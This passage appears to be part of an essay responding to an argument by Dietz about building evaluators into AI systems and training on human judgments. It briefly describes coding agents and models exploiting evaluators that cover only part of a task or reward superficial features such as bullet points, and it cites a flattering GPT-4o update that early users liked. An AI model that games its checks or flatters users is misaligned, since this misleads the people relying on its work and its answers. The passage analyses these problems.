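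Exact checks are a clearer exception, because building a complete test of correctness into a coding agent makes it write correct code. Building an evaluator into a system does harm only where the evaluator departs from what people want, as when tests cover only part of a program's job or a judge gives higher scores for bullet points.

Developers can train models on human judgment more easily than the argument implies. Llama 2's reward models were trained to imitate people's choices, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings. But a developer cannot have trained the current version on judgments that people have yet to make of it, which is consistent with Dietz's demand for fresh judgments in each cycle. Fresh judgments can still favour the wrong product, as they did when the first users of the flattering GPT-4o update liked it.
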